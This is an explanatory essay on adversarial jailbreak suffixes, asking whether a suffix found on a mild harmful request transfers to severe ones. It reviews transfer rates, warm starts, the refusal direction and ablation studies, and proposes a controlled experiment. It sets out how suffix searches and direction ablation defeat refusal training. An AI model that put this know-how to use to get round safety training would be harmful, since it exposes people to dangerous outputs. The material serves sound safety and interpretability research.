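# Why Adversarial Inputs Found on Mild Requests Also Work on Severe Ones

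## Refusal, adversarial suffixes and the question of severity

Developers use safety training to make AI chat assistants refuse certain requests, such as a request for a phishing email or for instructions on making a weapon. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that prevents refusal when added to the end of a request. Even when the search for a suffix targets a single request, the suffix often works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examined more than a thousand suffixes, each fitted to one harmful request on a small Google model. Most worked on over 2 percent of the 741 test requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

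An adversarial suffix found on one request can also work on much worse ones. For example, a suffix found on a request for help with a minor scam can also get the model to help with serious violence, even though it was trained to refuse both. One possible reason is that a single internal mechanism produces refusal for every kind of harm, so a suffix that disables it for the scam disables it for everything else. Other explanations are possible, and which one is correct matters to developers who want stricter safeguards for the worst harms than for petty ones.

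### How safety training produces refusal

A language model begins as a base model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

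*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to respond to safety-related prompts. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written policy. To produce training examples, the developers give a reasoning model the prompt and the policy, record its reasoning and answer, and discard unsafe results. They then train the model on these examples with the policy removed, so that it learns to follow the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI's older method rewarded the model based on whether it correctly refused.

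With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a graded reward. The grader gives each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. A very helpful answer that seriously violates the policy scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a polite refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Minor violations get an s between 0 and 1, so the severity of a violation now affects what the model learns. Researchers who study suffixes mostly work with open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, because they need access to the internals. Those models typically refuse with a short apology.

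### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

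Attention and the feed-forward network each add to the vector instead of overwriting it. If x is the vector at some position before a layer, the vector after the layer is x + a + m, where a is what attention adds and m is what the feed-forward network adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Its values at a given position and layer are the activations there.

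After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program chooses one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A chat program also wraps each request in a few fixed tokens, called the chat template, which mark where the request ends and the answer begins. The first word of the answer depends on the vector at the last template token. Information in the request can turn that word into an apology only if it reaches this position through attention, and a suffix, which sits between the request and the closing template tokens, can interfere with that.

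### What a direction is

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction as an arrow. Suppose a model's residual stream had only two dimensions and four requests produced the activations in the table below. The two harmful requests average (5, 4) and the two harmless ones average (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), so each request's position along the arrow is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

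| Request | Activation | Position along the direction | After a shift of (−1.5, −2) | After a shift of (−3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor scam | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Weapon | (6, 5) | 7.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Recipe | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| Tax form | (3, −1) | 1.0 | −1.5 | −4.0 |

Suppose this toy model refuses any request whose position is above 3. It then refuses the scam and weapon requests and answers the other two. A suffix that shifts activations by (−1.5, −2) gets the model to answer the scam request but not the weapon request. A suffix with twice that effect gets it to answer both, even if whoever found the suffix was targeting only the scam request. A shift of (4, −3) would change nothing because it is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction (0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0). The weapon request is further along the direction only because the example puts it there,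 and experiments would have to test whether the same is true of worse requests in real models.

Researchers find a real model's refusal direction by the same subtraction of averages, and test it by adding it to the activations or removing it from them. They compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is almost always close to 0, so a cosine that looks small can still be well above chance.

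Researchers have also used the measure to study how much of refusal comes from safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models already refuse to some extent, and that the refusal directions of two chat models carry over to their base models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found much less continuity in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with published training checkpoints. The cosine between the base model's nearest equivalent and the finished refusal direction was 0.155, about twice the value for a matched random comparison. A set of directions for moral content had almost reached its final form by the end of pretraining. The two results need not conflict, because the studies used different models and different tests, and a direction taken from a chat model can have some effect in a base model without matching the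 one the base model itself would yield. Both results are compatible with safety training building much of the refusal mechanism, and a mechanism common to many harms could arise at that stage.

### Suffixes and the ways they carry over

Researchers find adversarial suffixes through an automated search for strings that make a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They target the opening because a model that has begun by agreeing often goes on to comply.

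*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls the request on which a suffix was found the source, and the request on which it is then tried the target. A suffix transfers directly when it works unchanged on the target, and it is universal when it transfers directly to a large share of unseen requests. Researchers have not agreed on how large that share must be, and Ben-Tov and colleagues treat universality as a matter of degree. Suffixes can also transfer from one model to another, but that raises separate questions about how similar the models are.

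A warm start, which begins the search for a new suffix from one that worked on an earlier request, is a weaker kind of carry-over than direct transfer, where the same string defeats refusal on both requests. The old suffix need not work on the new request; it only has to be a better starting point than an arbitrary string. A curriculum repeats this over a series of increasingly hard targets, starting each search from the last successful suffix. A successful warm start shows only that some of the string's effect helps with both requests, and that part might have more to do with producing an agreeable opening than with refusal.

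The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate, the share of tested requests on which the model complies. Ball and colleagues define it for a single suffix s as

ASR(s) = (requests on which s succeeds) / (requests on which s was tried).

A suffix that succeeds on 30 of 100 requests has a success rate of 30 percent. This rate depends on which requests are chosen and what counts as success. Ball and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and it agreed with human readers 98.65 percent of the time in a check. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades each answer from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.65 or higher as successes. Rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. An average over a mixed set of requests can also hide the difference between mild and severe ones, since a suffix with a rate of 30 percent may have succeeded on the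 30 mildest requests or the 30 most severe.

### Severity, difficulty and harm category

Severity is how much harm would follow if the model fulfilled the request. Difficulty is how hard it is to find an input that makes the model comply. Harm category is the kind of harm, such as fraud, hate speech or weapons. These three properties can vary separately, though people often speak as if a "worse" request were also better defended and of a different type.

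A model might be asked for a crude joke about a neighbour's nationality, a forged parking permit, or a warm, well-written letter persuading a pensioner to move her savings to a stranger's account. The joke does limited harm, but a model may refuse it under almost any wording because it is obviously offensive. The letter could cost someone her life savings, but it looks like ordinary correspondence, and a model may write it if the request is phrased slightly differently. The permit is also fraud, but it is far less serious than the letter.

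Yuan and colleagues saw something similar in a real model. They worded a question about igniting fireworks in two ways, requesting the same information each time, and put both versions to o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training. o3 answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. An answer could do the same harm in both cases, so severity cannot explain the difference.

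How often a model refuses plainly worded requests is another separate quantity. It gives some indication of which requests training has taught the model to refuse, but a suffix may still easily get the model to answer a request it always refuses when plainly worded. The refusal rate also need not rise with severity. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, found that Gemma 2 2B refused 25 to 50 percent of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms but none of the questions closer to hazardous biology, to which it gave hedged answers. This result is at most an illustration, because it comes from a weekend project with a small set of questions, and a small Llama model showed the opposite pattern.

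Severity is awkward to measure. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorted 300 requests by ten topics and five harm levels, which keeps the category of harm separate from its degree. Refusal rose from 0.3 percent of "borderline" requests to 57 percent of "likely harmful" ones, the next level up. But the levels run from clearly safe to clearly harmful, so they measure how obvious the harm is rather than how severe it is. A clearly harmful request about petty fraud would be at the top level, along with one about a bomb. Comparing mild with severe harms requires a scale that places those two requests far apart.

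Harm categories do not cleanly separate mild requests from severe ones either. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a published scheme of 11 categories with five subcategories each. "Illegal activity" includes both theft and human trafficking. Weapons appear both there and under "physical harm", as "weapon making". "Adult content" ranges from pornography to adult-themed humour. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix fitted on some harm categories also worked on others, but transfer between categories does not by itself show transfer from mild harms to severe ones.

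### Three accounts of refusal

According to the shared-mechanism account, one internal mechanism produces refusal for all harms. The main evidence is that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal of harmful requests generally. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) adds that this direction is nearly the same across many kinds of harmful input, whereas mistaken refusals of harmless requests involve directions that vary with the task. The account is therefore most plausible for refusals of harmful requests.

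The harm-specific account holds that different internal mechanisms produce refusal for different harms. Training on separate written policies for separate categories, such as OpenAI's, could produce separate mechanisms. But the policies often call for much the same behaviour, and training might just as well connect many kinds of harm to one common response. Models carry the information that harm-specific mechanisms would need. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that the activation that yields a refusal score can also be used to distinguish ten harm categories, with an average score of 0.937 on a standard measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This does not show that refusal depends on that information.

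According to the mixed account, refusal has a shared core plus components specific to some harms. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) state this most clearly in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals unrelated to safety. The cosines between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them increased refusal in much the same way. The field has been moving towards intermediate accounts like this. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that researchers first found a single direction, and that later work found whole families of directions that can control refusal, as well as a separate direction for the harmfulness of the request.

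Suppose someone has a suffix that works on a minor scam and tries it on a much worse fraud and on a request about a weapon. If refusal is one shared mechanism, the category of the new request should not matter in itself. The suffix should fail only where the new request activates the mechanism more strongly than the suffix can counteract, as the weaker suffix does in the toy example, and a warm start should then save much of the search. If refusal is harm-specific, the suffix may well work on the worse fraud but should fail on the weapon request, however mild that request is, and a warm start should be no better than starting afresh. If the mixed account is right, success should drop between categories without falling to zero, and a warm start should help to a degree that depends on how much the two harms share.

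All three accounts allow a suffix to transfer from a small fraud to a large one, so this kind of transfer cannot distinguish between them. Tests across categories are more informative, and the best ones use requests that are equally hard to jailbreak. Otherwise, a suffix may fail on the weapon request either because a different mechanism produces the refusal or because the same mechanism responds more strongly. The mixed account is also weak because almost any partial transfer fits it, unless its defenders say in advance how large the shared part is.

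Even a suffix that worked on every request would not prove that refusal depends on a single mechanism. If the suffix prevents refusal by crowding the request out of the information that reaches the last template tokens, it would cut off the input to every refusal mechanism, whether there were one or a dozen. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that measure or alter the activations, because success rates alone are not enough.

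## What universal suffixes, warm starts and curricula have shown

Success rates can make some mechanisms behind refusal less plausible, but they cannot identify the actual one. The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers obtained the suffix. A suffix found on a single request is the most informative. The search did not select for strings that work on other requests, so if the suffix does work on another, the model must be handling the two requests alike in some respect. A suffix fitted to many requests is weaker evidence, because the search discards strings that work on only a few of them and may end with one that defeats several separate mechanisms. A warm start, where the search for a new suffix begins from an old one, is weaker still, because the old suffix can shorten the search even if it fails completely on the new request.

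### Suffixes found on a single request

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports results for 50 suffixes, each found on one request. The best one worked on 92 percent of the harmful requests on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, but the ordinary search reached only 2 percent on Llama-3. The best of 50 is not a typical suffix. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) produced 100 single-request suffixes on a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model, and one stood out for working across a wide range of requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that suffixes varied widely in strength.

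The typical suffix matters most for estimating how likely a scam suffix is to work on a weapon request, but even one very general suffix is evidence about the mechanism if luck cannot explain it. Suppose refusal consisted of ten unrelated mechanisms, and a suffix fitted to one of them had a one-in-five chance of defeating each of the others by accident. It would defeat all nine others with probability 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, and the best of 50 such suffixes would do so in only about one in 40,000 repetitions of the experiment. If the chance of defeating each mechanism were one in two, the best of 50 would defeat all nine about 9 percent of the time. A rate of 92 percent is therefore hard to explain with unrelated mechanisms unless accidental success is very common. Otherwise, the mechanisms would have to share something, but that could be an input or an output rather than the refusal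 mechanism itself.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, a study of a defence, tested whether the harm category makes a difference. They tried 15 suffixes, found on requests from five categories, on 29 other requests on Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable of their models. The strongest suffix came from a request about SQL injection, a common way of breaking into a website's database, and it worked on 27 of the 29. Those targets included requests about hacking cash machines, building bombs and making nerve gas. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a suffix found on a fairly mild request also works on very severe ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for each pairing of categories.

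| Suffix found on | Chemical or biological | Cybercrime | Harassment | General harm | Illegal activity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 48 | 38 | 53 | 67 | 54 | 67 |
| Cybercrime | 33 | 48 | 60 | 33 | 79 | 100 |
| General harm | 33 | 38 | 53 | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| Illegal activity | 43 | 39 | 45 | 50 | 78 | 100 |
| Misinformation | 21 | 29 | 60 | 0 | 56 | 100 |

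Wertheizer and colleagues concluded that the suffixes carry a general signal to comply, because they often did better on other categories than on their own. Cybercrime suffixes, for example, succeeded in 79 percent of attempts on illegal-activity requests but only 48 percent on cybercrime requests. However, that comparison is between targets of different difficulty. On the same targets, suffixes from the matching category usually did better than the average for the other four categories. They succeeded in 48 percent of attempts against about 33 for chemical or biological requests, 48 against 36 for cybercrime, and 78 against 65 for illegal activity. Most of the effect carries over between categories, but the category still seems to matter a little, as the mixed account predicts. Still, 15 suffixes are too few to measure the difference well, and the percentages suggest that the general-harm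 and misinformation results are each based on a single target request.

The experiment also mixes transfer between requests with transfer between models, because the 15 suffixes came from five models, only one of which was Mistral. Transfer between requests was under 1 percent on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, another open model, and 5.3 percent on Qwen-1.5-14B. Wertheizer and colleagues took this as a sign that suffixes carry over between requests only when safety training is weak. Vicuna does not fit that explanation, because searching for suffixes directly on it succeeded for 86 percent of requests, compared with 76 percent on Mistral. Suffixes from other models may have worked poorly on Vicuna, although it was itself one of the five sources.

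One defence retrains a model so that its activations on harmful requests no longer resemble those of a second model. It cut transfer between requests on Mistral from 51.3 to 1.8 percent, and the reduction was similar for suffixes from every category. A shared mechanism would explain this similarity. But the retraining adjusted every layer and pushed harmful requests towards refusal, so it could have strengthened several mechanisms.

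### Suffixes fitted to many requests

In 2023, a single suffix fitted to 25 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84 percent of 100 requests not used in the search, the result that first drew wide attention to adversarial suffixes. A suffix like this could work on new requests even if the model had a separate refusal mechanism for each kind of harm. Suppose a toy model refused scams according to the first number of its activation and weapon requests according to the second. A suffix fitted only to scams might shift activations by (−3, 0), which would not affect refusal of weapon requests. A suffix fitted to both might shift them by (−3, −3) and so work on new requests of both kinds. Unseen requests from categories that the search did not include are therefore a better test of whether different harms share a refusal mechanism.

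The 100 requests used in 2023 were not chosen for that purpose. They came from the same collection as the 25, and that collection is repetitive. Of its roughly 500 instructions, 25 contain the word "bomb". Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran a stricter test in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They fitted suffixes to 25 requests from a more varied selection, then tried them on 25 unseen requests from that selection and on four other collections. One of these contained 178 requests for hate speech, a subject absent from the requests used for fitting.

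Meade and colleagues reported detailed results for four models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. On all four, the suffixes raised attack success more on the 25 unseen requests than on the 25 used in the search. The suffixes also carried over, to similar degrees, to hate speech, to controversial topics such as vaccination, and to a collection that included theft, tax fraud and hacking. They did noticeably worse on 100 requests from an Anthropic dataset. The transfer to new subjects is better evidence for a shared component than the 84 percent. Meade and colleagues caution that all the requests were of similar length, and that they checked whether answers were harmful but not whether they were relevant or helpful.

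Models trained on human preferences, for example through reinforcement learning, were much more resistant. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, even on the requests used to find them, and two of the three had no effect at all. This is hard to reconcile with the 84 percent success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. Some of the gap may come from the judging. Earlier work often counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, whereas Meade and colleagues used a classifier to detect harmful content. Chance also has a large effect, since repeated searches on the same model can produce very different suffixes.

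### Warm starts and curricula

In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) started their search from a suffix found on an easier request. This raised success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54 to 68 percent and cut the average search from 510 iterations to 64. Another team that year used a similar start to raise success on the same model from 50 to 100 percent. Both are single-step curricula. Researchers have run longer graded searches against separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs, but we can learn little from those searches about how the model itself refuses.

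The number of iterations fell by 87 percent, from 510 to 64, but this does not show how much of their refusal mechanism the two requests share, because iterations do not measure how much of a mechanism a suffix has defeated. A search may need most of its iterations to find any string that affects the model at all, and then improve quickly. A small overlap between two mechanisms could therefore remove most of the iterations if it covers the slow part of the search.

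These results also don't show that the order of the requests matters. Both teams compared starting from a suffix found on an easier request with starting from an arbitrary one. To test whether an easier first request helps, they would also have needed to start from suffixes found on equally hard and harder requests. A suffix from any successful search might have worked just as well, in which case the curriculum adds nothing beyond the warm start.

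The old suffix may also save time mainly by producing an agreeable opening, which is the part of the target sentence that stays the same across requests. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, separated this opening from the request-specific rest. On Llama-2, starting points selected only for the agreeable opening led to success on 25 to 30 percent of held-out requests, compared with 13 to 24 percent for ordinary starting points, although the opening alone had a low success rate.

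A suffix can make an agreeable opening more likely than a refusal by raising the score of the agreeable opening or by lowering the score of the refusal, and success rates do not distinguish the two. A model gives each candidate token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score, so only the differences between scores matter. Suppose that, for a scam request, the first word of an apology scores 8 and the word "Sure" scores 3. The apology is then e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. One suffix might raise "Sure" by 6 points, to 9, and leave the apology at 8. Another might lower the apology by 6 points, to 2, and leave "Sure" at 3. In both cases, "Sure" becomes e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the apology.

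In the first case, whatever produces the apology is as active as before, but something else now scores higher. In the second, the suffix has weakened refusal itself. Both suffixes would fail on a worse request that gave the apology a score of 10, because the apology would still lead by one point. A warm start, or even direct transfer, could come from a general way of promoting "Sure" that leaves the refusal mechanisms for different harms intact and separate.

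An agreeable opening such as "Sure" has a low success rate on its own, because the model can still refuse after it or give an answer that does not address the request. Promoting this opening may explain much of the time saved by a warm start, but it less convincingly explains why some suffixes lead to full answers on most unseen requests.

### Universal suffixes without refusal

Universal suffixes also work on a system that has no refusal, which suggests that they don't exist only because refusal is a single mechanism. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a fixed question about a document, such as whether a news text is about sport, by giving a probability for each permitted answer. Jev writes no text, so it never declines to write any. Using one suffix for each of nine collections of documents reversed Jev's correct answers on 114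 of 264 held-out documents (43 percent), while a neutral note reversed none.

The suffixes also carried over between different questions. Across the 72 transfers from one collection to another, they reversed an average of 18 percent of answers. One suffix, found on scientific papers with a question about computer science, reversed 90 to 100 percent of the answers in five other collections. The mixed account predicts a similar pattern for refusal, with success dropping between tasks but not to zero. These tasks don't involve refusal, though, so a shared core of refusal can't explain the pattern here.

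The nine questions share a form of answer. Every suffix pushed towards "no", and eight of the nine contained a word for the negative answer. In a chat model, the agreeable opening could be a similar shared output. The comparison is limited because Jev is not a chat model, its internals are not public, and its suffixes consist largely of ordinary words. The result does not show that suffixes against chat models work by promoting an answer, but it does mean that universality alone is not evidence of a single refusal mechanism, since a shared output can be enough to produce it.

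### What is known about newer models

Most of these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024. The ordinary search succeeds much less often on many later ones. Wertheizer and colleagues measured a 2 percent success rate on Llama-3-8B even when the search ran directly on that model, matching the earlier work on Llama-3. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, of 4.0 percent on a standard set of harmful requests and 12.3 percent on requests for code, as judged by a language model.

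Results on proprietary models concern transfer between models, not between requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested prompt injections, which are text planted in material an AI agent reads, to divert the agent from its task. Suffixes found on a small Qwen model worked 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suffixes transferred poorly to other developers' models, but the results don't show whether a suffix found on GPT-5 would carry over from one harmful request to another.

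*SALSA* (2026), by contrast, reached 100 percent success on three recent open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, but it used many different suffixes rather than a single universal one. The two kinds of result are compatible because a model can be vulnerable on every request without any one suffix transferring well between requests. If each of 100 suffixes had an independent 4 percent chance of working on a request, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Transfer varies even among small open models. Ball and colleagues saw it often between requests on Qwen 2.5 and much less on Llama 3.2.

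### Difficulty does not follow severity

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Jia and colleagues found suffixes easy to produce for fraud requests and difficult for pornography requests. Fraud can cost people their savings, while pornography made by consenting adults is legal in many countries. Moving from fraud to pornography makes the search harder, but most people would not call pornography the worse harm. The improvement from 54 to 68 percent therefore does not show that a suffix found on a mild request helps with severe ones.

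The order of categories differs in other measurements. When Wertheizer and colleagues moved suffixes between five models, the success rate was 16.0 percent for general harm, 14.2 for cybercrime, 10.7 for harassment, 6.8 for chemical and biological requests, 6.4 for illegal activity and 2.6 for misinformation. Harassment was easier than chemical and biological requests, as expected if difficulty followed severity, but misinformation was harder than either. In their test on Mistral alone, misinformation was the easiest category, though this result is based on very few requests.

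*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports how often prompts that jailbreak a large model also work on small ones. Prompts about hacking and violence often transferred more than 60 percent of the time, while those about fraud, cyberbullying and illegal drug use generally transferred less often. The rate also varied with the large model. On the same two small models, prompts about violence from Llama-3-70B or Phi-3-medium worked 70 to 90 percent of the time, but those from Qwen1.5-72B often worked less than 20 percent of the time. Difficulty thus depends on the combination of request, prompt and model, and these studies show no fixed ranking of harms by difficulty.

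A low success rate can also be unrelated to refusal. In Wertheizer and colleagues' comparison of categories, copyright requests had the lowest rate, 0.6 percent, because only verbatim reproduction counted as success and a model cannot reproduce a text it has not memorised. Something similar could happen with severe harms. A small model willing to answer a question about nerve gas may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, and a strict judge would then record a failure that looks like robust refusal.

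### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies severity while keeping the rest of the request the same. An experiment that did so would use families of requests that share a topic and nearly all their wording. In one family, every request might be for a deceptive letter, with only the victim's potential loss changing, from the price of a coffee to a month's rent to a lifetime's savings. Another family might involve sabotage, with targets ranging from one household's heating to a hospital's power supply. Raters who had not seen the model's answers would separately grade how severe each request is and how obvious its harm is. The experimenters would keep only requests that the model reliably refuses without a suffix.

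They would then find suffixes on single requests at each level and try each suffix on requests at all the other levels, both milder and more severe. Testing both directions matters because a mechanism that responds more strongly to worse harms would make transfer easier in one direction than the other. In the previous section's toy example, any suffix strong enough for the weapon request also works on the scam, but one found on the scam may be too weak for the weapon request.

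Lopsided transfer could also mean that severe harms activate an additional component. Experimenters could tell these explanations apart by measuring how long a fresh search takes on each request, then looking separately at pairs of mild and severe requests that are equally difficult. The table shows what each arrangement predicts within one topic, if severe requests are otherwise harder.

| Arrangement | Mild to severe | Severe to mild | Equally difficult pairs |
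|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism with the same response to all severities | High | High | High both ways |
| One mechanism with a stronger response to worse harms | Lower | High | High both ways |
| Shared core plus a component for severe harms | Lower | High | Reduced both ways |
| Separate mechanisms for mild and severe harms | Low | Low | Low both ways |

The last column distinguishes the second arrangement from the third. Suppose a mild request needs a push of 4 against the shared core, and an equally difficult severe request needs a push of 2 against the core and 2 against an extra component. A suffix that does just enough for the mild request would fail on the severe one because it doesn't push against the extra component, while a suffix that does just enough for the severe request would push too weakly against the core to work on the mild one. With a single mechanism, both requests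 would need the same push, so a suffix for either would work on the other. Repeating the test within and across several topics would separate the effect of severity from that of harm category.

The experiment would need about 350 independent attempts in each direction to detect a drop in transfer from 40 to 30 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop. Attempts with the same suffix are not independent, so the number of different suffixes matters more than the number of requests each is tried on. The 10,000 suffixes per model that Ball and colleagues produced already cover both directions for every pair of 100 requests. Grading those requests for severity would be an easy first step, though it would not control for topic or wording.

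A second part of the experiment would test warm starts. For each severe request, the experimenters would compare searches that begin from a suffix for a mild request on the same topic, a suffix for an equally severe request on another topic, a string selected only for producing an agreeable opening, and an arbitrary string. If the suffix for the mild request saved no more time than the string selected for its opening, the saving would not be evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. The judges would score willingness to help separately from the quality of the help, so that they do not mistake a model's lack of knowledge for refusal. The experimenters could also record each request's activations with and without the suffix to check whether worse requests lie further along the refusal direction, and whether the suffixes that carry over are the ones that shift activations furthest in the opposite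 direction.

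## The refusal direction and the tests behind it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues altered the activations of 13 open chat models to see what refusal depends on. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a direction in the residual stream that affected refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing, and adding it caused the model to refuse. Most later work on refusal either uses their method or tests its limits.

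### Finding the direction

The method is the same subtraction of averages as in the toy example. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the template tokens after each request. For a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is

r = μ − ν,

where μ is the mean activation over the harmful requests and ν is the mean over the harmless ones. Researchers call this the difference in means.

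Each combination of layer and position gives a different r, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most. To qualify, a candidate had to cause refusal when added and barely change the answers to harmless requests when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might control only the wording of the apology. Their result therefore concerns the best candidate in each model, and many of the others may have little effect.

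### Removing and adding it

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. If r̂ is r divided by its length, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ · x is the position along the direction. In the toy example, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and the weapon request is at (6, 5), with a position of 7.6. Ablation moves it to (6, 5) − 7.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which has a position of 0. The scam request started at 4.8 and also ends at 0. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position, so that later layers could not write the direction back into the residual stream.

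Steering adds the difference in means to the activation:

x′ = x + r.

The researchers added r at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. In the toy example, this moves the recipe request from (1, 1) to (4, 5). Its position along the refusal direction rises from 1.4 to 6.4, above the threshold of 3, so the model refuses to provide a recipe.

The average position of harmless requests may differ from 0, and in the toy example it is 1.2. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that interventions should account for this constant, and found that methods that ignore it can make a model produce nonsense. This is a problem for the ablation test, because a model that produces nonsense has also stopped refusing.

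### Refusal before and after

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection that covers ten categories of harm. They searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and used a classifier to identify unsafe answers. The models refused most of the requests before ablation and few afterwards, and the share of unsafe answers rose. Adding the direction made the models refuse most of 100 harmless requests.

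In a replication on Llama-3.1-8B, published as a blog post, a list of refusal phrases flagged only 3 of the 100 JailbreakBench answers after ablation, and all three were compliant answers that contained a word such as "cannot". After steering, the model refused 99 of 100 harmless requests. The exception was a request for the first line of a story. When the author added a much longer vector in the same direction, the model repeated the word "prohibited".

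He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran a stricter statistical test on five models. They tested whether there is a direction whose removal prevents refusal on more than 90 percent of harmful requests. They accepted this claim for each model after only 120 to 200 requests, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below 5 percent. The models originally refused 65 to 91 percent of 572 harmful requests, but at most 1.4 percent with the direction removed. Adding a direction made them refuse 94.5 to 99.8 percent of harmless requests. He and colleagues counted a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in the first 12 tokens, so they would have missed cases where a model began to answer and then stopped.

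The effect varies in strength across recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer models. After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair refused anywhere from 1 percentage point less often to 37 points more often than the older one.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat successful steering as evidence that a direction is sufficient for refusal, and successful ablation as evidence that it is necessary. A direction is sufficient if adding it to an otherwise intact model causes refusal, though the model still needs its later layers to turn the direction into an apology. A sufficient direction need not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues found that the gap between refusal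 of harmful requests and refusal of benign ones was widest at intermediate steering strengths and closed at higher strengths.

A direction is necessary if refusal fails without it, but more than one direction can be necessary. Several different directions do seem to control refusal. Wang and colleagues extracted directions by three methods in two models and found that distinct directions controlled refusal about equally well. One direction was enough in each case, and adding more helped little. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. A cone contains every weighted sum of its basic directions in which no weight is negative.

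Removing any one of several different directions could stop refusal because they all overlap with the same underlying one. If refusal depends on a single direction d, removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with d removes 0.8², or 64 percent, of an activation's component along d. The remaining 36 percent may be too little to cause a refusal. Two such directions on opposite sides of d would have a cosine of only 0.28 with each other, yet removing either could stop refusal.

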